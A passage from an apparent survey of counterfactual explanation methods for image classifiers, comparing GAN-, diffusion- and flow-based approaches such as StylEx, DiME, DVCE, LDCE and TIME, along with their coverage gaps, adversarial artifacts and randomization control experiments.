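| Perceived age | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Perceived gender | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |

This is probably the earliest direct measurement of a coverage gap in a counterfactual method. The retinal classifier detects diabetic macular edema, a swelling at the center of the retina. The standard GAN generated only healthy-looking eyes. It was presumably trained on the same photographs as the StylEx generator, so its data included the disease but ordinary training failed to capture it. Signs of disease in eyes and leaves are subtle and localized, and a GAN can omit them while still producing realistic images.

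Adding the classifier made almost no difference on faces. Counterfactual methods are often tested on face photographs, so a method can do well in these tests even if its generator would fail badly on other kinds of images.

On perceived age, the earlier selection method flipped 16.9 percent of the labels, while AttFind flipped 93.0 percent with a standard GAN. The features that differ most between young and old faces are apparently poor predictors of which edits change the classifier's output. AttFind does better because it runs the classifier on every edit.

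The ablation removed both the classifier loss and the conditioning on $C(x)$, so it doesn't show which one closed the gap. There is also little independent confirmation. van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, rebuilt StylEx from the only model its developers had released, which was for perceived age, and found the same leading attributes. They could not test the effect of including the classifier in training because the training code was not public and, according to the developers, training took about a week on eight GPUs. Their own small models of handwritten digits did not always converge, and one that did had been trained with a classifier that always predicted "8".

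A second replication with the same title, *[Re] Explaining in Style*, trained low-resolution models on three datasets and broadly supported the original claims, including that changing a few attributes is enough to flip labels. It also found that changing more attributes made the images less realistic, as measured by how far their overall statistics differed from those of real images.

### What the repair leaves open

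The classifier loss is an average over training images, so it barely penalizes the generator for leaving out rare features. If one photograph in a thousand has a date stamp, and leaving it out raises the loss for that image by 1.76, as in the example of the diseased eye, the average loss rises by less than 0.002. The generator could therefore omit a rare shortcut even though the classifier relies on it heavily when it is present.

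The loss also compares only the classifier's outputs, so a generator can satisfy it by replacing one feature with another that has the same effect on the score. The reconstruction loss penalizes this only weakly when the feature is small. A 10-by-10-pixel lesion covers 0.15 percent of a 256-by-256 image, and getting its brightness wrong by half the full range adds less than 0.001 to the average pixel error. Conditioning on $C(x)$ may make such replacements easier. Because the generator receives the classifier's output, it could draw some sign of disease even if the encoder had missed the actual lesion.

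StylEx trains a separate generator for each classifier, which makes classifiers harder to compare. In the xGEMs experiment, both hair-color classifiers used the same generator, so the difference between their explanations could be attributed to the classifiers. With StylEx, some of the difference might come from the generators, particularly if training is as unstable as van de Geijn and colleagues found it. Training several generators for one classifier would show how much its explanations vary by chance, but each generator would take a week to train on eight GPUs.

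AttFind can find only attributes that single coordinates control. This worked badly for cats and dogs, where changing ten coordinates flipped the classifier's decision on only 25 percent of the images. Flipping 94 percent took 40 coordinates, and a list of 40 small changes is hardly a usable explanation.

*CheXplaining in Style* (Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues, 2022) applied StylEx to chest X-rays and replaced AttFind with EigenFind, which tests only the eight leading principal directions of the StyleSpace, each a combination of coordinates. On 600 images for each of three conditions, AttFind found counterfactuals for 94 to 96 percent and EigenFind for 91 to 95 percent, but EigenFind cut the search time from 12 hours to 5 minutes.

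The saving is large, but EigenFind takes its candidate directions from the generator before running the classifier, so they are unlikely to include a feature that varies little in the generator's images. The two different sets of edits also flipped almost the same share of labels, which shows that a high flip rate reveals little about an explanation.

StylEx edits its reconstruction of a photograph, not the photograph itself, so detail can also be lost before any search begins. Van de Geijn and colleagues found that the original model's reconstructions of new faces were rather blurred. Progressive Exaggeration had a similar problem on chest X-rays, where Singla and colleagues report that it preserved the size and shape of the lungs but reproduced the collar bones and breast anatomy poorly.

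### Signals that people cannot see

A generator might also achieve a low classifier loss by adding a pattern too faint to see, as in adversarial examples, while leaving the visible content almost unrelated to the label. The 100 percent flip rate on retinas would then be little evidence that the visible edits show signs of disease.

This has happened in CycleGAN, a related system that trains two generators. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) studied a version in which one generator turned aerial photographs into maps and the other turned the maps back into photographs. The training loss penalized differences between the original and restored photographs. A map omits most of what a photograph contains, yet the restored photographs had details missing from the maps, such as black dots on a white roof that the map showed as plain gray.

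The missing details were in a faint, high-frequency pattern on the map. Random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 disrupted the restoration almost as much as stronger noise did, and ordinary JPEG compression destroyed the pattern. Chu and colleagues could also add an invisible pattern to almost any map and make the second generator produce an aerial photograph of their choice. They warn that the same thing may happen wherever a loss function chains networks together, and mention GANs and perceptual losses (LPIPS is one) as cases to check. Later work treats the problem as established. For example, *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) describes how it can create label errors in synthetic microscopy images, and attributes these errors to a mismatch between the source image and the generated one.

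Progressive Exaggeration seems most at risk, since it uses the same kind of round-trip loss as CycleGAN and also trains its generator to produce whatever classifier output the user requests. StylEx applies its classifier loss to reconstructions, so it doesn't directly train the generator to flip labels. Its fixed classifier is also reason to expect less of the problem, because CycleGAN's second generator trained alongside the first and became more sensitive to the hidden pattern. Another reason is that a retinal image can show a lesion openly, whereas CycleGAN had to hide the dots on a roof because a map has no visible place for them. These differences don't rule the problem out, since a fixed classifier can still respond to faint patterns.

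Participants in the StylEx user study could see and name most of the changes, so the edits had visible content. The study does not show that this content flipped the labels. A coordinate that adds glasses, for example, could also add a faint pattern, and the pattern could be what changes the classifier's output.

One fairly simple check is to compress or slightly blur the edited image and see whether the label changes back. Another is to run a different classifier, on the assumption in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (2021) that tiny adversarial changes tend to affect only the model they were made for. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* reports that three independent classifiers all shifted in the intended direction on diffusion-made edits of colorectal cancer tissue. This is good evidence against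 a pattern that works on only one model, but the classifiers could still have been responding to correlated features that the generator added. Nobody seems to have published either check for StylEx, so the size of the risk is unknown.

### GAN-based explanation since StylEx

Some later methods keep a GAN but choose the edits differently. In *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis*, the user lists attributes in text, and CLIP, a model that relates text to images, connects them to StyleGAN edits. The method measures how sensitive the classifier is to each attribute. This is convenient for testing a suspected shortcut, but it can't reveal one that the user didn't list.

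*Morphometric Explanations for Deep Learning Based Neuroimaging Classifiers* uses a GAN to predict a displacement field, which specifies how far to move each part of a brain scan, and applies it to the original scan. This prevents the generator from adding new tissue. By design, it also means the explanations can't show a lesion that changes the brightness of the tissue without changing its shape.

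The classifier-free method by He and Gori still uses StyleGAN2. It addresses the reconstruction problem by editing in a feature space called $F$, instead of the usual $W$, to preserve more detail.

Much recent work has moved to other generators. *LeapFactual* (2025) and *CounterFlow* use flow matching. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* uses diffusion models for retinal images, the domain where the standard GAN had failed completely. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) designed the latent search in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* to work with new generative models as they appear.

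StylEx's retinal GAN learned to draw disease because StylEx used the classifier to train it. Methods that search pretrained generators, such as those of Zeid and Bender, skip this step, so their coverage depends on what the generators learned without the classifier.

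## Diffusion methods: edits by guided denoising

StylEx includes the classifier in the generator's training. Most diffusion methods instead start with a trained generator and use the classifier to guide each denoising step during the edit. The generator still produces the whole image, and many of these methods add other networks or filters that also affect the result.

### The guided step

The basic procedure adds noise to a photograph up to a chosen step $\tau$ and then removes it gradually. At each step $t$, the diffusion model takes the noisy image $x_t$ and outputs a mean $\mu(x_t)$ and a variance $\Sigma(x_t)$ for a slightly cleaner image. Without guidance, the next image is a random draw from that distribution. Guidance shifts the mean:

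$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(x_t) - \Sigma(x_t)\,\nabla_{x_t} L,\;\; \Sigma(x_t)\big)$$

The loss $L$ is low when the classifier outputs the target class and the image stays close to the original. Only the gradient term depends on the classifier.

Ordinary classifiers learn from clean photographs, so their outputs on noisy images are unreliable. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) introduced DiME, which gives the classifier a denoised version of the image at every step. On celebrity faces, DiME flipped 97.9 percent of the labels, compared with 19.7 percent when the classifier received the noisy image. Computing every gradient on the original photograph also avoids the noise, but this method ignores the changes already made and flipped only 70.0 percent.

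To get the denoised version, DiME pauses at each step and runs the generator without guidance until all the noise is gone. One explanation takes about 1,800 runs of the network. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, the paper that introduced DVCE, use a one-step estimate instead:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

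Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction of the noise. FastDiME, a successor to DiME, also uses a one-step estimate, so its compute time grows linearly with the number of steps rather than quadratically.

In both cases the classifier's gradient is computed on an image that partly comes from the generator. Suppose the noise erases a date stamp and the generator never produces date stamps. The denoised image has no stamp for the classifier to respond to, and the finished edit will lack one even if the classifier ignores stamps. DiME, for example, visibly fails to reproduce the exact shapes of hands and pendants.

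The two methods also differ in how they carry the gradient from the denoised image back to the noisy one. DVCE passes it through the denoising network, which tends to suppress the part of the gradient that leads away from realistic images. DiME produces its denoised image through a long chain of steps, and passing the gradient back through all of them would take too much memory, so it only rescales the gradient. The later denoising steps then have to remove any adversarial pattern the gradient contains.

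### How much noise to add

The starting noise level controls how much of the image the generator can redraw. The table shows this effect for the earlier example, in which wrinkles and gray hair have a correlation of 0.8 in the generator's images. The classifier uses only wrinkles, and the ideal guidance is the same at every noise level. A smaller $\bar\alpha_\tau$ means more noise.

| $\bar\alpha_\tau$ at the start | Change in wrinkles | Change in gray hair, relative to wrinkles |
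|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| 0 (pure noise) | 1.00 | 0.80 |

When the method adds only a little noise to the image, the gray hair hardly changes, but the wrinkles hardly change either. The method would need guidance about 11 times as strong to change the wrinkles as much as it could when starting from pure noise.

Jeanneret and colleagues found that too strong a gradient adds noise unlike any the diffusion model was trained on, and the model turns this noise into artifacts. They warn that these artifacts "may coincide with patterns that impact the classifier response", which would make the result partly adversarial. As the noise level approaches zero, the generator redraws almost nothing and the method comes close to the pixel search that produces adversarial examples.

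More noise doesn't reliably prevent them, however. Augustin and colleagues started halfway through the noising process and guided the edit with an ordinary ImageNet classifier, a Swin Transformer. A photograph of a ladybug hardly changed, yet the classifier became 99 percent confident that it showed a weevil.

DiME starts at step 60 of 200. Raising the start from step 50 to step 70 increased the share of flipped labels from 92.4 to 99.7 percent, but it also moved the images further from the originals and worsened their Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) from 20.2 to 23.2. FID compares the overall statistics of edited and real images, and lower is better. DVCE starts at step 100 of 200, chosen by comparing images made from three starting points.

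The effect was larger in TIME, a method based on the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion and described in *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* by Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie. With the guidance strength fixed, moving the starting step from 25 to 30 to 35, out of 50, raised the share of labels flipped from 41.0 to 74.0 to 92.9 percent. It also lowered a score for how closely the edited face resembled the original from 0.86 to 0.67.

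These experiments balance flipped labels against image quality and closeness to the original, but they don't measure how many of the extra changes matter to the classifier. In the table above, going from $\bar\alpha_\tau = 0.9$ to $0.5$ triples the relative change in gray hair, yet a developer who tracked only the flip rate would see an improvement. An auditor could edit the same photograph at several noise levels and compare the results. A change that shrinks faster than the others as the noise decreases, as gray hair does here, may well come from the generator.

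### DiME's perceptual loss

DiME's diffusion model learned from CelebA faces without labels, so information about the target class has to come from the classifier. The generator can still add features that usually accompany the ones favored by the classifier. When DiME turned men into women, it added lipstick and heavy makeup, and Jeanneret and colleagues suspect that the classifier relies mainly on these. They may be right, since removing makeup was enough to flip the label in two edits from woman to man. But women in CelebA often wear makeup, so the generator may also have added it to accompany other features typical of women.

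To keep the edit close to the original, DiME uses a perceptual loss similar to the LPIPS term in StylEx, based on VGG19, an older image-recognition network. The loss is small for changes that barely alter VGG19's features, so between two changes that affect the classifier equally, DiME favors the one that alters those features less. When an edit fails to flip the label, DiME tries again with more weight on the classifier. The lowest of its three classifier weights was enough for 80.1 percent of the images.

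### DVCE's cone

The ladybug result led Augustin and colleagues to add a second, adversarially robust classifier, trained to keep its labels under small adversarial changes to the image. The gradients of such classifiers look much more like visible features than those of ordinary classifiers. DVCE combines the two classifiers by projecting the robust classifier's gradient $w$ onto a cone of 30 degrees around the explained classifier's gradient $v$.

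If $w$ is already within 30 degrees of $v$, DVCE follows $w$. Otherwise it follows the direction on the edge of the cone that is closest to $w$:

$$u = \cos 30^\circ \, \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert} + \sin 30^\circ \, \frac{w_\perp}{\lVert w_\perp\rVert}$$

where $w_\perp$ is the part of $w$ perpendicular to $v$. DVCE then rescales the result to a fixed length, so only its direction matters. Since $\cos 30^\circ \approx 0.87$ and $\sin 30^\circ = 0.5$, a classifier step of length 1 on the edge of the cone goes 0.87 along the explained classifier's gradient and 0.5 at right angles to it. Up to half the step's length can therefore be perpendicular to that gradient. To first order, this part has no effect on the explained classifier's output, and the robust classifier alone determines its direction.

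DVCE's step as a whole still raises the explained classifier's score, provided the two gradients are less than 120 degrees apart. DVCE sets the angle to 30 degrees to stay near the explained classifier's gradient.

However, the perpendicular part is probably close to its maximum most of the time. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has almost 200,000 values, and two gradients in that many dimensions are rarely within 30 degrees of each other. The denoiser is also likely to weaken the explained classifier's part more than the robust classifier's, because it tends to remove the fine, noise-like patterns that make up much of an ordinary classifier's gradient and keep patterns that resemble image content. If it kept 10 percent of the explained classifier's part and 80 percent of the robust classifier's (invented numbers), their contributions to the image would be 0.09 and 0.40.

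The angle tests fit this account. DVCE often failed to produce any features of the target class at angles of 15 degrees or less, but produced them in every example at 30 degrees or more. In *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Schrodi, Farid and colleagues removed the explained classifier and used only the robust one, which gave images that looked very similar to DVCE's.

The explained classifier does seem to have some influence. The robust classifier's edits toward "Granny Smith", an apple variety, contained stray text, but the text did not appear when DVCE explained two ordinary classifiers. Augustin and colleagues also tried three different robust classifiers and found that the choice mattered about as little as the random seed. That comparison is limited because all three had similar robust training on ImageNet and could share the same visual biases. The paper's benchmark scores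 and user study don't test the cone, because they used DVCE to explain a robust classifier and DVCE omits the cone in that case, so the evidence for the cone consists of selected pictures.

### ACE and LDCE: filtering the gradient

Jeanneret and colleagues followed DiME in 2023 with ACE, which runs an adversarial attack on the classifier but passes the image through the diffusion model before it reaches the classifier, so faint patterns that the denoiser removes can't help the attack. ACE then compares the result with the original photograph, keeps the regions that differ most and restores the rest, using the inpainting method RePaint to blend them.

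The restoration accounts for much of ACE's apparent realism. In the comparison published with TIME, one version of ACE had an FID of 26.1 on smile edits without restoration and 3.2 with it, while the share of flipped labels stayed at about 95 percent. Restoring the original pixels is reasonable because it removes the generator's accidental changes, but ACE chooses which edited regions to keep by how much they changed. Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* that irrelevant context can change more than the region that explains the decision. Entangled gray hair that changes 0.8 times as much as the wrinkles could easily be kept, while a small mark that matters a great deal to the classifier might be removed.

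LDCE, the method of Schrodi and colleagues, needs neither a robust classifier nor a generator trained for the task. Its text-based version edits images in the latent space of Stable Diffusion and filters the classifier's gradient with a technique called consensus guidance. The generator predicts the noise twice, once with a prompt naming the target class and once without a prompt. The difference between the two predictions gives the direction in which the generator would move the image toward that class. At each location in the latent image, LDCE measures the angle between this direction and the classifier's gradient, and sets the gradient there to zero if the angle exceeds a threshold, which was 50 degrees for ImageNet and 90 degrees for faces.

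On ImageNet, the filter improved the FID from 38.0 to 21.0 but reduced the share of flipped labels from 98.5 to 84.4 percent. So for about one image in seven, the classifier changed its label only when LDCE kept the parts of the gradient that didn't align with the generator. Some of those parts were surely adversarial noise. Others may have been shortcuts. If the generator doesn't associate date stamps with the target class, there is no reason to expect a gradient that adds one to align with it.

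Schrodi and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can suppress the classifier's signal, but say that it adds no features, unlike DVCE's robust classifier. In principle, though, the filter could turn noise into a weak push toward a recognizable picture. Stable Diffusion's latent image has four values at each location, and in four dimensions a random direction falls within 50 degrees of a given one about 12 percent of the time. The filter would therefore keep about that share of a completely meaningless gradient, and everything it kept would point roughly toward the generator's own version of the target class.

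LDCE has nevertheless revealed real weaknesses in a classifier. When a ResNet-50 misclassified young bald eagles as kites, LDCE's edits changed the prediction to bald eagle by adding the white head and tail of an adult. Schrodi and colleagues then collected 50 real photographs of bald eagles without these features, and the classifier misclassified 88 percent of them. This is good evidence because no generator made the test images, although young eagles also differ from adults in other ways.

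They also checked an edit that changed a person's glasses along with the perceived age. They used a separate editor, InstructPix2Pix, to add glasses to 50 young people, which moved the classifier's output 7.6 percent toward "old". Removing glasses from 50 old people moved it 8.7 percent toward "young". This check is weaker because InstructPix2Pix is itself built on Stable Diffusion and may have changed more than the glasses.

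### Generators that learn the classifier's labels

TIME doesn't use the classifier's gradients, so it also works when an auditor can only submit images and read the labels. It keeps Stable Diffusion fixed and learns new vectors that a prompt can include like ordinary words. One set of vectors describes the classifier's training images in general, and another describes the images to which the classifier assigns a particular label. To explain a decision, TIME converts the photograph into a noisy image using the prompt for its current label, then denoises it using the prompt for the target label. It runs the classifier on the result and, if the label hasn't changed, tries again with more noise or stronger guidance.

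Images with the same predicted label share more than the features the classifier used. The photographs that the wrinkles-only classifier labels "old" also show more gray hair, and a vector learned from them cannot separate gray hair from wrinkles. TIME can therefore produce the same error, $(1, 0.8)$, as an ordinary latent-space search, and it has no gradient to correct it.

TIME also works less well when the label depends on a small part of a complex scene. With a classifier that labels driving images as "stop" or "move forward," it flipped 81.8 percent of the labels but altered most of the picture. Its changes included removing red lights and adding motion blur. Jeanneret and colleagues still consider such edits useful for debugging, but a viewer would have to guess which change mattered.

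*LeapFactual* also conditions its generator on predicted labels, using a flow between random noise and the latent codes of images. It runs the flow backward under the current label to remove the information associated with that label, then forward under the target label to add new class information. The paper calls these steps lifting and landing, and proves that under ideal training the information lost in lifting is exactly the class information supplied as the condition. The theorem doesn't distinguish features that the classifier uses from features that only accompany its labels.

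*LeapFactual* has a different aim from an audit. A classifier's learned boundary may be in the wrong place, so an edit that stops there may not look like a real member of the target class. The method therefore tries to continue past the learned boundary to the true one, which suits its other purpose of producing new training images. But if a classifier relies on a shortcut, it mislabels images between the two boundaries, and an edit that crosses this region includes changes beyond those needed to change the classifier's prediction.

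*CounterFlow* groups the training images by predicted label, pairs each one with a similar-looking image from the target class, and trains a flow to turn the first image directly into the second. An extra loss rewards steps that the classifier assigns to the target class. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the flow changed 100 percent of the labels to the target. Without the extra loss it still changed 68.9 percent, so learning to turn one class into another was enough to change the label in most cases.

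*CounterFlow* also shows the classifier's label along the path from the original image to the final edit. In most of the examples the label changes early, and the paper concludes that most of the path serves to make the new class plausible. So much of the visible difference between the two images may be unnecessary for changing the label. The later changes could still raise the classifier's confidence, but a viewer who compares only the first and last images can't tell whether they do.

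Jeanneret and colleagues tested a version of DiME that stops the guidance as soon as the denoised image flips the label. It flipped almost as many labels as the full method (97.3 versus 97.9 percent), but the classifier's average confidence in the target class was 65 percent instead of 92. Its FID was also slightly worse, so stopping early did not make the images more realistic.

### Generators trained on other data

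LDCE and TIME use Stable Diffusion instead of training a generator for each dataset. For LDCE, this also helps when the classifier's training data is private. SCE-LITE-HQ (Zeid and Bender, 2026) also uses pretrained diffusion or rectified-flow models.

The gradients come from a smoothed copy of the classifier, as in the method of Bender and colleagues. The copy is trained to reproduce the original's outputs, with additional training on blended images, softened labels and adversarial examples. This seems safer than DVCE's robust classifier, because the copy is at least trained to imitate the classifier being explained. But training against adversarial examples favors robust features, so the copy could miss a subtle pattern that the original uses.

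SCE-LITE-HQ also restores the original image wherever the current edit has changed it only slightly. For a second explanation of the same photograph, it blocks edits to the regions that the first one changed. This could reveal a feature that a larger, entangled change had hidden, if the feature is in another part of the image and the generator can draw it.

Pretrained generators also differ in how much information they receive about the target class. Augustin and colleagues chose a diffusion model trained without labels so that all class features would come from the classifiers. LDCE uses the name of the class only in its filter. Luu and colleagues avoid a robust classifier because it may obscure the contribution of the classifier being explained, but they give their generator the target class as text during denoising. A text-to-image model can generate a Persian cat without a classifier,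 so their edit could show convincing Persian features that the classifier had little influence on.

Whether a generator trained on other data reduces the bias depends on where the misleading correlation comes from. A generator and classifier trained on the same data can learn the same misleading correlations. DVCE's edits toward "tench", a fish, contain human hands and faces because many of ImageNet's tench photographs show an angler holding the catch. DVCE's diffusion model was also trained on ImageNet, so the hands could have come from either model. An earlier method that edits pixels without a generator found the same features for the robust classifier, which is independent evidence that this classifier associates them with tench. If a generator that didn't associate tench with hands still produced them under the classifier's guidance, that would also point to the classifier.

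The outside generator has its own correlations, however. Suppose wrinkles correlate at 0.8 with gray hair in the classifier's data, but at 0.2 with gray hair and 0.8 with old-fashioned clothes in the new generator's images. The edit for the wrinkles-only classifier then becomes $(1, 0.2, 0.8)$ for wrinkles, gray hair and clothes, respectively, so the misleading change to hair mostly disappears but a misleading change to clothes appears. Coverage may also get worse, because a general collection of images is less likely to contain the marks of one hospital's scanner or one archive's date stamp. Schrodi and colleagues warn that general-purpose models may do poorly on biomedical images and may carry social biases.

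In one of the few direct comparisons, LDCE edited faces using ordinary Stable Diffusion and then a version fine-tuned on the celebrity faces used to train the classifier. Fine-tuning improved the FID from 13.3 to 12.1 for smile edits and from 13.9 to 12.8 for age edits, while the share of flipped labels changed by less than half a percentage point. This suggests that the general model is adequate for faces, which are plentiful in its training data. The experiment provides little evidence about rarer kinds of images, and the scores don't show whether the two generators changed the same features.

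An auditor could explain one classifier with several generators and treat any change that appears with only some of them as suspect. The generators should come from different families, because two versions of Stable Diffusion deviate from real photographs in much the same way. Even then, agreement between generators would be weak evidence that the classifier uses a feature like gray hair, which accompanies wrinkles in almost any collection of photographs. A feature that none of the generators can produce would also be missing from every edit.

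## Control experiments with a random classifier or none

Experimenters can test the generator's influence directly by keeping the generator and either replacing the classifier with an untrained one or removing it. If an edit looks the same afterward, it doesn't explain the original classifier. If the edit changes, the classifier had some influence, though perhaps not on every visible change.

### The randomization test

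Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced this kind of test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Saliency maps highlight the pixels that supposedly matter most to a classifier's output. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer from the output downward, and compared the maps before and after. In another, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorized them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. The maps from Guided Backpropagation hardly changed, however many layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, which looks like a reasonable explanation because it traces the object's outline, even though it uses no classifier.

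A generator can also make images that seem to explain a classifier but don't depend on it. *GANMEX* (2020) uses a GAN to make counterfactual images that serve as reference points for saliency maps. For comparison, it also tested a stand-alone GAN, which made similar images without depending on the classifier. Randomizing the classifier layer by layer changed neither the stand-alone GAN's images nor the saliency maps based on them.

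In the earlier example, wrinkles and gray hair have a correlation of 0.8 in the generator's images. Suppose a random classifier's weights are equally likely to point in any direction. In about 80 percent of the edits, wrinkles and gray hair then increase or decrease together, with the smaller change at least half as large as the other. If the edits followed the weights, the share would be about 20 percent. So most random classifiers would produce edits that look like a sensible change of age, but an edit toward "old" would be as likely to make the face younger as older. Adebayo and colleagues found something similar with a method called Integrated Gradients. After randomization, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map, but the signs of the pixel values no longer matched. An experimenter should therefore record which way each feature changes, as well as whether the picture makes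 sense.

Passing a randomization test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed that maps of pure noise score almost perfectly, because they never resemble the maps from before the randomization. The same problem affects diffusion methods, which draw new noise at every step. When Jeanneret and colleagues ran DiME five times on the same photographs with the same classifier, the average LPIPS distance between the edits was 0.213. A different edit after swapping the classifier might therefore reflect only this variation. Using the same random seed for both classifiers would help, as would comparing the difference between classifiers with the difference between seeds.

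Binder and colleagues also argue that a good method can do badly on the randomization test. Randomizing only the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, and if those don't respond to the surface of a lake, no network built on top of them can. A faithful explanation should therefore stay partly the same. Guided Backpropagation, which fails the test, beat plain gradients in tests that blur the regions an explanation marks as important and measure the effect on the output. Binder and colleagues conclude that randomization should not be the only criterion for ranking methods. A completely untrained network avoids most of the problem with intact lower layers, but not the problem with noise.

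*Feature Accentuation* (2024) edits an image to strengthen a chosen output of a network. When the network's layers were randomized, the method behaved roughly as it should. As more layers became random, its edits to a photograph of a junco, a small bird, first drifted toward seemingly random targets. With still more random layers, the method stopped changing the image, because the term that keeps it close to the original outweighed the network's influence.

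### An untrained classifier in a diffusion method

In *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023) ran the largest experiment of this kind on counterfactual images. They guided one diffusion model, trained on ImageNet without labels, with seven classifiers. One of these, RandomNet, had the architecture of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, but random weights. For each classifier, they edited 50 photographs from each of six classes toward each of eleven target classes. They repeated this in four variants, with and without DVCE's cone projection and with and without the denoised estimate that DVCE gives the classifier. This made 3,300 edits per classifier in each variant, and 92,400 in total.

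Their two main measures are target accuracy (TA) and oracle target accuracy (OTA). For a set of photographs $X$, a classifier $f$, an oracle classifier $f_o$ and edits $x'$ toward the class $y'$,

$$\text{TA} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x') = y'\big], \qquad \text{OTA} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{1}\big[f_o(x') = y'\big]$$

TA is the share of edits that the explained classifier assigns to the target class, and OTA is the share that another classifier, the oracle, assigns to it. Every trained classifier except SimCLR also served as an oracle for the other classifiers' edits. The table gives results for pairs of similar classes, such as cheetah to leopard, using the denoised estimate. The OTA ranges show the lowest and highest values across oracles.

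| Explained classifier | TA, with cone | OTA, with cone | TA, no cone | OTA, no cone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 84% | 66–76% | 84% | 65–76% |
| AlexNet | 99% | 32–43% | 98% | 3–10% |
| UNet encoder | 99% | 36–57% | 95% | 5–30% |
| ConvNeXt | 95% | 28–54% | 83% | 1–20% |
| Swin Transformer | 90% | 30–64% | 71% | 1–28% |
| SimCLR | 45% | 7–20% | 57% | 1–3% |
| RandomNet | 0% | 14–23% | 0% | 0–4% |

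RandomNet's gradient contains no information about leopards, and RandomNet never assigned an edit to the target class. Yet the oracles assigned 14 to 23 percent of its edits to that class with the cone, compared with 0 to 4 percent without it. The diffusion model alone therefore rarely produced the target class, and nearly all of the meaningful content came from the robust classifier that DVCE adds. Väth and colleagues reach the same conclusion. The robust classifier was also one of the oracles, but the other four, which had no part in making the edits, gave similar figures. For less similar target classes, the figure with the cone was only 5 to 8 percent.

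The diffusion model still changed the images a good deal. Without the cone, the edits for RandomNet had an average LPIPS distance of 0.22 from the originals, compared with 0.28 for the trained AlexNet, so much of the visible change would evidently have occurred with any classifier.

SimCLR is a trained network with an accuracy of 74 percent, but with the cone, every oracle accepted fewer edits from it than from RandomNet. Väth and colleagues suspect that SimCLR's gradient often conflicts with the robust classifier's, and that the compromise between them is not a useful direction. RandomNet may interfere less because the denoiser removes most of its meaningless gradient.

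AlexNet and RandomNet differ only in their weights, so comparing them shows what AlexNet's training contributed. With ConvNeXt as the oracle, the shares of edits in the target class were:

| | No cone | Cone |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1% | 17% |
| Trained weights | 8% | 38% |

Training added 7 percentage points without the cone and 21 with it. The two classifiers strengthen each other's effect, so neither number measures AlexNet's separate contribution. The other three oracles that can evaluate both networks show the same pattern.

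As a remedy, Väth and colleagues propose rejecting any edit that the explained classifier does not assign to the target class. This would remove all of RandomNet's edits, but RandomNet is an easy test because it also assigned none of the other classifiers' edits to their target classes. A network trained on shuffled labels would be a harder test, since it has learned to make confident predictions and might assign some edits to their target classes.

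The rule would also exclude almost none of the edits made for AlexNet, which accepted 99 percent of them. The rule checks only validity, so an edit would pass even if the robust classifier supplied the leopard's spots while a faint adversarial pattern flipped AlexNet's label. This seems to have been common, because AlexNet still accepted 98 percent of the edits made without the cone, while the oracles accepted only 3 to 10 percent. AlexNet therefore hardly needed the visible features that the cone added.

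Väth and colleagues consider the cone critical for getting real counterfactuals instead of adversarial examples. But they say that a low OTA should not count against the method, because it may show that a classifier relies on features that have little to do with the class. If that is true of AlexNet, the cone makes explanations of AlexNet easier to read by adding features that the classifier doesn't need.

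### Denoising with no guidance

Jeanneret and colleagues tested DiME's diffusion model without guidance by adding noise to face photographs up to DiME's usual starting step and having the model remove it. This flipped 8.6 percent of the labels, compared with 97.9 percent for the full method. Among the images whose labels flipped, the unguided ones were about as realistic as the guided ones (FID 53.2 against 50.2), and their pixel values differed slightly more from the originals.

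So most of DiME's flips require guidance. The comparison doesn't isolate the classifier, though, because the unguided version also drops the losses that keep the edit close to the original. A cleaner control would keep those losses and remove only the classifier's term.

Even then, the difference between two flip rates would not show how much of each picture comes from the classifier. Suppose guidance by the wrinkles-only classifier flips every label and unguided denoising flips none, so that subtraction attributes the whole effect to the classifier. If each edit is $(1, 0.8)$, gray hair still makes up 44 percent of the total change, even though the flip rate would be the same without it.

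### Counterfactuals made without a classifier

A method can reach a high flip rate without using the classifier. He and Gori's method, which uses none, takes two sets of images, such as brain scans with and without tumors, and swaps the features specific to each set. It divides each scan's latent code into a part common to both sets and a part specific to the scan's own set, and two losses keep these parts separate. One penalizes the common part if a discriminator can tell from it which set the scan belongs to, and the other penalizes it if a second network can predict the specific part from it.

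He and Gori then ran a separately trained classifier on the edited scans and compared the results with those of diffusion methods that do use the classifier.

| Method | Uses the classifier | Labels flipped, adding a tumor | Labels flipped, removing a tumor |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and Gori | No | 95.3% | 91.4% |
| ACE | Yes | 97.7% | 89.5% |
| DiME | Yes | 94.7% | 74.1% |
| FastDiME | Yes | 90.5% | 69.6% |
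| TIME | Only its labels | 38.9% | 34.1% |

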